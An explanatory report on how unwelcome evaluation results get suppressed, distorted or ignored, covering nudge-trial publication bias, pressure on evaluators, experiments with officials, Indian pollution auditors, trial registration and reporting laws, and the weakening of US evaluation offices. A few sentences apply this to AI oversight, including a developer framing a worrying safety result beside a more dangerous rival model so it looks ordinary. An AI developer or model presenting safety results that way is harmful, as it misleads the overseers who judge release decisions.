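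DellaVigna and Linos analyzed 126 of these trials, which covered about 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. Comparable trials in academic journals averaged 8.7 points, about six times as much. A school district that relied on the journals would greatly overestimate the effect of rewording a letter.

The nudges in the two sets of trials covered different topics and used different methods, and the academic trials had much smaller samples. DellaVigna and Linos used a statistical model to separate the causes of the gap. They attributed about 70% of it to selective publication, made worse by the small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

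Selective publication distorts findings more when samples are small, because only an overestimate can reach statistical significance. Suppose a reminder truly raises sign-ups by 1.4 points and a small trial has a margin of error of 4 points. The trial will find a significant increase only if its estimate is above 4 points, nearly three times the true effect. If journals publish mainly significant results, every small trial they publish as a success will exaggerate the reminder's effect.

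These results could have gone unpublished without anyone suppressing them, because researchers may not bother to write up a dull result and editors may turn it down. The 70% figure depends on the model being right about how publication works, but the basic comparison doesn't, and no other count here is based on such a complete list. The finding may not apply to major programs, because a minister who has promised to turn around 120,000 families has much more reason to hide a failure than a city trying out a new envelope.

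### What evaluators say about pressure

Researchers have asked evaluators what happens when they discuss a draft with a sponsor, since counting reports can't show this. In 2013 Michael Morris and Brittany Clark published an online survey of members of the American Evaluation Association. Of the 940 who responded, 42% said they had come under pressure to misrepresent their findings. The pressure usually came from whoever had commissioned the evaluation, and was usually meant to make the program look better than the data justified.

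The 42% is the share of evaluators who reported ever being pressured, and many evaluators have done dozens of studies, so the share of evaluations that sponsors try to distort could be much smaller. If every evaluator had done 20 studies, each with the same independent risk of pressure, a risk of 2.7% per study would be enough for 42% of them to have been pressured at least once (1 − 0.973²⁰ = 0.42). The real risk could be well above 2.7% if most of the pressure comes from a few difficult sponsors who repeatedly put it on the same evaluators.

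Evaluators who have come under pressure have more reason to answer a survey about it, so surveys may also overstate how common pressure is. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 evaluators have come under pressure. If half of those 200 reply but only a fifth of the other 800 do, there will be 100 replies from the first group and 160 from the second. About 38% of respondents would then report pressure, nearly twice the true rate of 20%.

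Other errors make the figure too low. Evaluators who gave in may not want to admit it, even anonymously, and some who refused may have lost their contracts and left the profession. An evaluator who guesses what the sponsor wants and softens the report in advance will truthfully say that nobody applied pressure.

In 2014, the GV314 Group, a team at the London School of Economics, published a survey of academics who had done research under contract to the British government. The academics described officials trying to influence the work at several points, from how they set up the project to their comments on drafts. An official who writes a narrow question into the contract may not need to dispute the findings later. Academics with permanent posts can probably resist pressure more easily than a consulting firm that depends on its next government contract, so the survey may understate the problem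 for evaluators in general.

In 2017, Lyn Pleger and colleagues compared surveys of evaluators in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland, and found reports of pressure in all four countries, so the problem is unlikely to come from one country's political system. But the surveys reached different kinds of evaluators, so small differences between the countries don't mean much.

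Nearly all of this evidence comes from evaluators. A sponsor who asks an evaluator to replace "the course had no effect" with "the study found no clear effect" is correcting an error, but an evaluator who is proud of the first version might remember the request as pressure. Pleger and Fritz Sager later proposed separating influence that improves or supports an evaluation from influence that undermines or distorts it. The distinction is sensible, but sponsors and evaluators will often disagree about which kind of influence they are looking at. Sherman's comments on Shapland's draft, for example, could be either kind.

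A better survey would ask the evaluator and the sponsor about the same recent study and compare the study's draft with the published version. But sponsors rarely release drafts, and readers can compare the two versions of the Troubled Families evaluation only because somebody leaked the draft.

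## Experiments on how decision-makers treat unwelcome evidence

Officials may fail to act on a published finding, as many school districts did with the evaluations of D.A.R.E. Case histories rarely show why, because a district that keeps a failing program usually has several reasons. Researchers have therefore run experiments with real officials, in which they randomly vary one thing, such as whether a result fits the official's politics, and measure what the officials then believe or do.

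### Politicians who misread a simple table

In November 2014, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, invited all 2,445 city councilors in Denmark to take a survey, and 954 did. The councilors first said whether they thought public bodies or private contractors were better at providing public services, which is a long-running argument in Danish politics. Later, about half of them saw invented figures for two schools, such as these:

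| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

Half of the councilors had to say which of two schools performed better. In one version, the public school had more satisfied parents, but the private school had the higher satisfaction rate, 84% (47 of 56) compared with 77% (107 of 139). Some councilors saw the numbers swapped between the schools, and some saw the schools named "School A" and "School B". The other half of the councilors did a similar exercise about road maintenance.

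With neutral names, about three-quarters of the councilors answered correctly, whatever their politics. With the real labels, 84% to 98% were right when the figures fully supported their views, but only 38% to 61% were right when the figures most contradicted them. (Guessing would give 50%.) The pattern was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, reasoning toward the conclusion one wants instead of the one the evidence supports. When the larger number favors the public school, a councilor who dislikes the school has more reason to work out the percentages than one who likes it.

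The researchers expected more evidence to overcome this. In another experiment, they showed the councilors one, three or five rows of results for a public and a private rehabilitation center, with the same center ahead by a similar margin in every row. When the private center was ahead, the share of the strongest supporters of private services who answered correctly rose from 77% with one row to 92% with five. Among the strongest supporters of public services, it fell from about 49% to 42%. The gap between the two groups grew from 28 to 50 percentage points.

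The fall from 49% to 42% could easily be chance, so it doesn't prove that extra evidence backfires. The gap also didn't grow significantly when the public center was ahead. The safer conclusion is that more evidence mostly helped the people who already wanted to believe it.

Some of the councilors may have known a lot about private schools and reasonably trusted that knowledge over one table, although the question asked only about the table. People also sometimes answer factual survey questions by expressing an opinion, especially when nothing depends on the answer. Baekgaard and colleagues accept that politicians might read more carefully when more is at stake.

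In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan tested a possible remedy, making politicians justify their judgments, and found that it led them to rely more on their existing attitudes and less on the data. Politicians were also harder to correct than the general public, perhaps because defending a position is part of their job. Dahlmann and Petersen, two of the Danish researchers, are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they argue that few politicians can keep their credibility if they deny clear evidence for years. This process is similar to the one in Weiss's theory of enlightenment and just as slow.

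### Officials who accepted bad news

Brazilian officials were much more receptive. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) recruited 764 officials at conferences, about half of them mayors. Each official guessed how much an early childhood program would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to get the result of a real trial. They bid an average of 45 of their 100 tickets, worth about $36, and 99% bid something. Most then got the result whatever they had bid, so the researchers could also see how the less interested officials responded.

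On average, the officials moved about a third of the way from their own guess to the trial's result. The largest of the four trials on offer was the Head Start trial, and its result was worse than most of them expected. Those who saw it first lowered their average estimate from about 0.42 standard deviations to 0.35. Officials gave bad news about as much weight as good news, although 28% didn't change their estimates at all. (Some of those may have changed their minds by too little to show up, because the survey recorded answers only in steps of 0.1.)

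*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports a less reassuring result from an experiment with 400 policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated how much a program would raise school enrollment and assigned probabilities to the possible effects to show how sure they were. They then saw invented results, randomly chosen to be better or worse than they had expected.

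The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the new result, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. People gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news. Suppose an official expects a gain of 3 percentage points and gives bad news a weight of 0.4. A result of 1 point would lower the official's estimate by 0.8 points, while a result of 5 points would raise it by 1.1.

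Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, though the evidence for this was weaker. In a simulation, someone with both habits who read six typical studies would expect a gain of 4.5 points, when the evidence justified 4.1. They would also be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The researchers among the participants showed no clear advantage over the policymakers, so technical training may not do much to prevent these errors.

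The two experiments disagree less than they seem to. In Brazil, the extra weight on good news was 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.13, so a modest bias of 0.1 is consistent with both results. Vivalt and Coville's estimate also shrinks to 0.08, and is no longer statistically significant, without the many answers that fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The best guess is probably that officials lean slightly toward good news when a result has no particular political meaning, which is a much smaller problem than the one in Denmark.

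### Believing a result and acting on it

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether information changes policy. In 2016, they randomly selected 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session about research on tax reminder letters. These letters are cheap, and trials had shown that they get more people to pay. About 38% of the invited mayors came. The researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and found that attending had raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 32%.

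The estimated effect and its margin of error were both about 10 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large as the estimate. The mayors may have responded more to the idea of the letters than to the evidence, since a plain recommendation might have worked as well. The news was also welcome, because it offered mayors more revenue for very little money. The experiment shows that some officials will use good news if somebody brings it to them, but it doesn't show what they do with bad news.

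American cities that ran their own trials did less with the results. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomized trials in 30 cities. The trials came from the same outside nudge unit that had given DellaVigna and Linos its full records. The cities later used the tested message in only 27% of cases, even though their staff had helped design the letters and emails and had cleared the legal and political obstacles beforehand.

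The strength of the result made surprisingly little difference:

| Result of the trial | Share of messages that cities adopted |
|---|---|
| No improvement, or a worse outcome | 25% |
| Better, but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Better and statistically significant | 30% |

Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but there were so few trials that the difference could be due to chance. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the low adoption, since 14 of the 15 staff members who mentioned remembering their results had them right.

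The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities that had been doing so adopted the new version 67% of the time (14 of 21 trials), compared with 12% (6 of 52) when the trial introduced a new message. Researchers and nudge-unit staff who forecast the results had expected a gap of about 11 percentage points, not 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to *organizational inertia*, the tendency of organizations to keep doing what they already have staff and routines for. A city that mails a water bill every month only has to change the wording, whereas a new reminder needs someone to take charge of sending it. When cities didn't adopt a new message, they nearly always sent nothing.

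Cities weren't randomly assigned to have existing letters, so departments that already sent letters could differ in other ways. But the gap was just as large between trials within the same city, and it didn't shrink when the researchers accounted for policy area, effect size and staff seniority. When they asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, making adoption a priority for the city's leaders ranked near the top and stronger evidence ranked near the bottom.

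### Showing officials how much a result matters

Officials may also underreact because they find it hard to judge how large an effect is. Toma and Bell (2022) tested this with US federal employees in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*. The sample was 192 employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Each employee read about six hypothetical programs, which differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and whether they changed the outcome people ultimately cared about. The employee then gave the highest cost at which they would fund each program.

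The researchers measured responsiveness as an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in the price an official would pay when a program's impact grows by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, officials would pay twice as much for twice the impact. Their elasticity was 0.33, so doubling the impact raised the price by only about 26% (2 to the power of 0.33 is 1.26). Members of the public were even less responsive, at 0.21.

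Two simple changes helped. Showing two similar programs side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, so that doubling the impact raised the price by about 51%. Giving officials the annual cost per person affected raised the elasticity by 0.20, although they could have calculated that cost from the information they already had. Vivalt and Coville similarly found that people responded more appropriately to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of its margin of error.

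An official may have good reasons to pay less than double for double the impact, since an agency may value launching a program at all or have a fixed budget. But a calculator changed officials' answers so much that it suggests they weren't just stating firm preferences. Whoever chooses the comparison can also influence how the reader judges a result. An AI developer could make a worrying result look ordinary by putting it beside one from a competitor's more dangerous model, even if a comparison with a safer earlier model would make the problem obvious.

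### Why some officials resist and others don't

The experiments asked very different things of the people in them:

| Experiment | Why the evidence might be unwelcome | What acting on it required |
|---|---|---|
| Baekgaard and colleagues | It contradicted their politics | A survey answer |
| Vivalt and Coville | It was worse than they expected | A survey answer, or advice on a small grant |
| Hjort and colleagues, beliefs | It was worse than they expected | A survey answer |
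| Hjort and colleagues, reminder letters | It wasn't | Sending letters |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | A message they had helped design had failed | Dropping or changing a message |
| Toma and Bell | It wasn't | Naming a price |

Political stakes probably explain much of the contrast between Denmark and Brazil. Both experiments involved elected local politicians, so politicians can't be closed to all evidence. The Danes were reading about an issue that divides them ideologically, and their bias disappeared when the researchers removed the labels. But the Danes had to work out the percentages themselves, while the Brazilians were given a finished result, so presentation may explain part of the difference. Fear of losing an election probably matters less, since Brazilian mayors who couldn't run again responded much like those who could.

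Cost doesn't explain what the American cities did. Existing messages had the same advantage over new ones whether the messages went out online, at almost no cost per message, or by mail, where the city had to pay for printing and postage. But both kinds of message are cheap, and the result could easily be different for an expensive action.

Routine is the best-supported explanation, at least for small changes. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalyzed the Brazilian data and found that the research session had a larger effect in places that were already sending taxpayers some kind of message, although they note that another model could explain this too. Inertia should be even more of an obstacle to bad news about an established program. A trial's new letter lapsed when it got no further attention, but a school district's program continues after a null result unless someone acts on it. An AI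 model with a fixed launch date likewise goes ahead unless somebody decides to stop it. Making a test result a required part of an existing release review might help, much as new wording was easier to adopt when there was already a letter to put it in.

No participants in these experiments stood to lose their own program, budget or job. Vivalt and Coville came closest to testing a real funding decision. They had 308 participants divide money among cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. People who saw more favorable results for cash transfers gave them 7.1 percentage points more of the money, and people who saw wider margins of error gave them 8.4 points less. But the amount was small, the money wasn't the participants' own, and none of them had spent years promoting cash transfers.

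Higher stakes could make officials more careful, because a wrong answer would have real consequences for them. But higher stakes could also make a bad result much harder to accept, as seems to have happened with the ministers behind Troubled Families. Researchers can't easily settle this by experiment, since few governments would let them randomly assign negative results to programs and see which ones close. They could use real budget records instead, but according to Michelle Rao, an economist who studies evaluations and government spending, researchers had not yet rigorously studied how evaluation results relate to spending.

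## Experiments on rules that make evaluators and sponsors report bad news

Researchers can study rules that make it harder to avoid reporting bad news, even if they can't easily make officials welcome it. The best evidence comes from a randomized experiment with pollution auditors in India. The evidence from medical trials and psychology papers is weaker because nobody assigned the rules at random.

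### Auditors who worked for the polluters

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant, as sponsor, hires and pays the auditor, who acts as the evaluator. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. For example, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

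Plants, auditors and the regulator all still considered the reports unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimate in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time). Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. At that price, an auditor who took all the samples would usually lose money, while one who made up the readings could earn a profit and also give the plant a passing result.

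The researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, using a lottery to pick them. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
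- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. These colleges never audited plants of this type themselves, so they weren't competing for the same clients.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

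The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors.

### What changed in the reports and in the air and water

At plants that hired their own auditors, the audits were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that only 41% were. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The back-check readings didn't cluster there, as they would have if plants had really cleaned up just enough to meet the limit.

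| Last audit season of the experiment | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False passes, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Average gap between audits and back-checks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 too low |

The false-pass rate is the share of readings within the limit in the audits minus the share within the limit in the back-checks. The new rules cut this rate by about 80%, although some auditors evidently kept misreporting readings.

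The same audit firms that misreported for paying clients were much more accurate when the client couldn't choose them, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass at the assigned plants. Reported pollution was also 0.13 standard deviations higher. For a standard measure of organic waste in water, that is a difference of about 27 milligrams per liter, against a legal limit of 30.

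The plants under the new rules probably became cleaner, but it is hard to say by how much. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, with a margin of error of 0.19. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

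Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Accurate reports probably affected the worst polluters most because the regulator imposed severe penalties mainly for extreme violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

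### Why the parts needed one another

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. With higher pay but no back-checks, an auditor could invent the readings and keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks would do little as long as plants chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment at the old price would leave many auditors unable to afford the sampling.

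The experiment can't confirm this reasoning, because every plant under the new rules got the same package. With only 473 plants, testing each part separately would have left too few in each group for useful estimates. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus started. This is consistent with auditors reporting more honestly to earn the bonus, but anything else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year could also explain the jump.

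It is therefore unclear whether a cheaper version would work. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund, as some have proposed, would copy only one of the four parts, and it might achieve little if developers could still choose which evaluators the fund paid.

The new rules protected findings during measurement and reporting, but they didn't ensure that an audit took place. Between 26% and 36% of the plants filed no report, depending on the year and the group. Some had closed or disputed that the requirement covered them, but some of the dirtiest plants probably preferred to risk the penalty. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors.

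The rules nearly doubled the auditor's fee. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the total cost at about $1,300 per plant, including new pollution controls, and the benefits at about $7,300. The regulator's attitude may have mattered as much as the money. The regulator helped design the experiment, wanted accurate readings and had a record of punishing violations, while an agency that commissions a study of its own program has less reason to want accurate results.

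### Heart trials that had to name their main outcome

Researchers can also mislead people with accurate readings, which a back-check won't catch. In a drug trial, they may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and other outcomes, then present whichever one improved as the main outcome. Trial registration makes this harder by requiring researchers to name their main outcome in a public database in advance.

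*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

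The later trials also show how registration could have caused the drop. In 12 of the 25, a heart-related measure other than the main outcome improved significantly. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterward, they might have presented nearly half of these trials as successes, close to the earlier rate.

Competition from better treatments doesn't explain the drop in success rates well, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. Unpublished failures can't account for it either. Kaplan and Irvin found ten trials without a published main result, but even if all ten had been early failures, the earlier success rate would still have been 43% (17 of 40).

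A change in what the trials measured explains little of the gap. Many early trials measured outcomes such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can often improve more easily than it can prevent deaths. But among the trials in their list that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, seven of the 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

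The main weakness of this before-and-after comparison is that all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so it can't separate the effect of registration from other changes over the same period. Ordinary heart care had improved by the 2000s, which left less for a new treatment to add. The heart institute had also taken a more direct part in running its trials. In addition, 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before the US registry opened in 2000, so their researchers registered them partway through. Registering late can still stop researchers from switching outcomes once they see the final results, but it is a weaker commitment than registering at the start. Registration probably contributed to the drop, but it is unlikely to have caused all of it.

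Registration takes little work, since researchers mostly have to fill in a form and keep it up to date. It protects the report stage by letting readers compare the outcome that researchers promised with the one they emphasized. It also puts the trial's existence on record, which, under the disclosure model, makes silence more suspicious, but it doesn't require anyone to release the results.

### A legal duty with little enforcement

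In 2007, Congress required sponsors of many drug and medical device trials to post results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The government took a decade to settle which trials the law covered, so the first results under the clarified rules weren't due until January 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day a report is late.

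DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify as due by September 2019:

| Status of the 4,209 trials | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted on time | 1,722 | 41% |
| Results submitted late | 964 | 23% |
| No results submitted | 1,523 | 36% |

The share of trials reported on time had stopped improving by July 2018. Companies reported on time more often than universities and other private sponsors did. The US government had the lowest rate, reporting 31% of its own trials on time.

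DeVito and colleagues estimate that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion in fines by then. They found no fines and no public record of any other enforcement. A sponsor that reported a year late could have been fined about $3.65 million. If the chance of paying that fine were one in 10,000, the expected cost would be $365, probably less than the wages for preparing the results.

The FDA told the researchers in 2018 that it preferred voluntary compliance and concentrated on riskier or more important trials and on repeat offenders. A sponsor with an ordinary overdue trial had little reason to expect enforcement action. The FDA's approach is a reasonable way to use limited staff, particularly since half of the trials had 57 or fewer participants. The law also lets sponsors apply for more time when a product isn't yet on the market, and the researchers excluded 666 trials that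 had received such an extension.

The law still seems to have had some effect. Submissions rose sharply as the one-year deadline approached, and the median trial reported only 59 days late. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report than those with few, so many of the missing results may reflect a lack of staff and routine, much like the lost research in British departments. DeVito and colleagues didn't compare favorable results with unfavorable ones, so their count can't show how many sponsors were hiding bad news. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals instead.

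They also had no comparison group of sponsors who faced real enforcement. The FDA has since acted in some cases. Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on noncompliance says that the agency first sends a preliminary notice inviting the sponsor to correct the problem, and can follow up with a formal notice and fines. The campaign group UAEM counted five formal notices and no fines, and reports that the notices usually got sponsors to comply. If so, the FDA may not need to collect much in fines, as long as sponsors think a letter is likely. But the FDA chose these five sponsors, so we can't infer from them how thousands of others would respond.

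Formal notices were still rare enough in November 2026 for the trade press to report them. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that Duchesnay and Addex had received them the month before. Europe has a similar problem. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, reports that 48% of results were posted within the legal time limit and that the European regulator is planning new enforcement measures.

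Sponsors seem to do better when a regulator asks for a particular study. RAPS's *Study*, a 2026 news report from a professional society for regulatory staff, covers the follow-up studies that the FDA attaches to some drug approvals. Companies completed them for nearly nine out of ten drugs, and the vast majority of the results became public. That share includes results published in journals, so it isn't directly comparable with the 41% or the 64%. Still, companies have a reason to comply, because the FDA knows that each study should exist and they will probably need its approval again.

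A reporting law protects evaluations at the stage when results are released. Sponsors have to spend staff time complying and sometimes lose commercial secrecy, and the government has to pay someone to pursue late results. In the US, more than a third of the results were still missing even though there was a public list of trials, a deadline and a large fine available by law.

### Journals that accept a study before it has results

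Unwelcome results can also go unreported because journals won't publish them. *Registered Reports*, an early argument for a new kind of journal article, points out that scientists had few incentives to repeat earlier studies or report negative results. In a registered report, researchers send the journal their question and methods before they know the results. Reviewers can ask for changes, and the journal then commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

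*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers chose which format to use, so the two sets of papers may cover different kinds of hypotheses. They may prefer a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis, for instance when repeating an experiment whose result they suspect was wrong. Registered reports would then contain more negative results even if the format had no effect on honesty.

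A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole gap. Suppose a typical study detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. If a share h of the hypotheses are true, the share of positive results should be:

0.8 × h + 0.05 × (1 − h)

A 44% rate requires an h of about 0.52, so roughly half of the hypotheses in registered reports would be true. No value of h gives 96%, because even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of results would be positive. Ordinary papers could honestly reach 96% only if nearly every hypothesis were true and nearly every study were large enough to detect it, which is hard to believe. Scheel and colleagues also think less selective publication and fewer false positives are a plausible part of the explanation for the lower rate in registered reports.

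The format mainly protects the release stage, but early review also helps with measurement because researchers can still fix a weak design. They have to wait for reviewers before collecting data, which can take months, and they give up some freedom to change their plans. The journal risks publishing dull results. Its promise to publish binds only the journal, so a researcher who dislikes the result can still withdraw the paper, and a sponsor who controls the data may be able to insist that the researcher do so.

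## What laws and independent offices have protected, and how they failed

A law or a contract can bind the sponsor of a study, whereas a journal's promise to publish doesn't. The United States, Britain and Mexico have tried to stop sponsors from blocking unwelcome evaluations, and their arrangements allowed some very awkward findings to be published. Officials who later weakened these arrangements tended to end contracts, cut staff or close the office, and seldom attacked the right to publish directly.

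### A secretary who couldn't block a report

In 2002 Congress created the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the research arm of the US Education Department. The U.S. Code's *Authority to publish* (2018) lets the IES director publish evaluations "without the approval of the Secretary or any other office of the Department". The secretary gets an advance copy but cannot veto publication. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Education Sciences Reform Act* (2017), the director serves a six-year term, so a new president may inherit the previous president's choice.

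President George W. Bush signed the law but added a statement that the director should publish under the secretary's supervision. Education Week (2002) noted that this seemed to contradict the text of the law. IES nevertheless went on to publish bad news for three administrations:

- In 2008 it reported on Reading First, Bush's program of about $1 billion a year for teaching young children to read. Evaluators compared schools that had narrowly qualified for a grant with schools that had narrowly missed one. Teachers in the funded schools spent more time on reading, but their pupils' comprehension didn't improve significantly.
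- In January 2017, in the last days of Barack Obama's presidency, it reported that a multibillion-dollar program of grants to failing schools had no significant effect on test scores or graduation.
- Three months later, under an education secretary who had spent years campaigning for private school vouchers, it reported on vouchers in Washington, DC. After a year, children who used one scored about 7 percentile points lower in math than they would have without it.

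These reports don't prove that the law made the difference, since the secretaries might have released them anyway. The closest comparison is the delayed Upward Bound evaluation, which was managed by a different office in the same department that lacked the IES director's right to publish. But that is only one case, and it involved a real dispute about the sample.

The right to publish also did not protect the methods of the next study. In May 2017, Congress renewed the Washington voucher program and barred future evaluations from using children who had lost the voucher lottery as a control group. That comparison had made the bad result hard to dismiss. Supporters had proposed the ban before the result came out, and they reasonably objected to turning children away for the sake of research.

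### Ending a study instead of hiding it

In February 2025 the Education Department began canceling contracts at its research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences (IES). GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, published in December 2026, counts 108 canceled contracts, including some for studies that Congress had ordered. Education officials told GAO that the department hadn't consulted the institute's acting director. A source in NPR's *Trump administration targets Education Department research arm in latest cuts* said that one canceled study was testing digital learning tools that students in several states were already using.

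IES then lost most of its staff. Of the 192 people who worked there in January 2025, 170 had left within a year, mostly through layoffs. Its statistics center shrank from 104 people to 12.

The director still had the right to publish, but a study that is stopped halfway has no final results to publish. Nothing on record suggests that the department chose which contracts to end based on what the studies were finding, and it ended so many at once that this is unlikely, so this wasn't suppression in the strict sense. But an official who did fear a particular result could end a study's contract early and truthfully say that no report existed.

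The department said it wanted efficiency and more resources for students, parents and teachers, which is a legitimate aim, and some research probably wasn't worth its price. The way the department made the cuts is harder to defend. It told a court that IES needed only 20 staff to meet its legal duties, but GAO found no analysis to support that number. IES later rehired at least seven of the people it had laid off, advertised at least 12 more jobs and identified canceled contracts that it needed to restore or replace.

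For 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut the institute's budget from $793 million to $261 million, according to the Department of Education. Congress instead provided $790 million and told the department to support enough staff for the institute to do its legal duties, according to *FY26 Offers Hope for IES and the Science of Reading Hearing* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of scientific societies. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was then slow to release the money. In early September 2026, $180 million was weeks from expiring, according to Lieberman's *Ed. Dept. Risks Letting $180 Million for Research Expire as Deadline Looms* (2026). Lieberman's *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* (2026) later reported that the institute spent more than $170 million before the September 30 deadline. Funding that arrives this late can keep an institute open, but it makes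 a five-year trial hard to plan.

As of September 2026, two people were filling five of the six leadership positions at the Institute of Education Sciences (IES). The director was still an acting one, so nobody had the protection of the six-year term. The Department of Education's *Reimagining the Institute of Education Sciences* (2026), a report by Amber Northern, an adviser to the secretary, proposes ways to rebuild the institute. Northern listed independence among the principles to keep, according to *Reimagining IES Report Offers Recommendations for “Relevance and Renewal”* (2026) by AERA, the main association of US education researchers. FutureEd, an education think tank, noted that the department hadn't committed to any of the recommendations when the report came out.

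### Standards that the budget office rewrote

The Evidence Act of 2018 covers evaluation across the large federal agencies. Each agency must publish plans for what it will study and appoint an evaluation officer based on expertise, without regard to political affiliation. The law doesn't give these officers a right to publish like the one at IES. It requires OMB to write the standards, which OMB has done twice, first in Vought's 2020 memorandum and then in *Evaluation and Evidence-Building Activities* (2025), which came out after Vought had returned to run the office.

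| Subject | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political pressure | Agencies should insulate evaluations from political influence | Evaluators need "an appropriate level of independence"; no mention of political influence |
| Authority over findings | Evaluation staff can approve methods and release findings | Evaluation staff can "share results with relevant stakeholders" |
| Bad results | Agencies should commit to releasing all findings, including unfavorable ones | Agencies should publish results clearly and in detail |
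| Choice of questions | Agency leaders and others identify priorities | OMB must approve each agency's three to five priority questions |

OMB describes the new version as streamlined, and it keeps independence and transparency as standards. It may be easier to follow than Vought's longer text, but it drops the phrases an evaluator could have quoted to a political appointee who wanted to hold back a report. It also doesn't specify whether the 2020 memorandum still applies. Some agencies, including OPM, the federal personnel office, have kept the older wording in their own policies.

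OMB also now expects agencies to finish each planned piece of research within 12 months. Officials often need answers that quickly, and evaluators have a reputation for delivering results too late to inform decisions. But the Upward Bound trial followed students for most of a decade. An agency can still divide a long study into yearly pieces, though each new plan gives someone a chance to stop it. A seven-year study with a 90% chance of approval each year would have a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of reaching the end.

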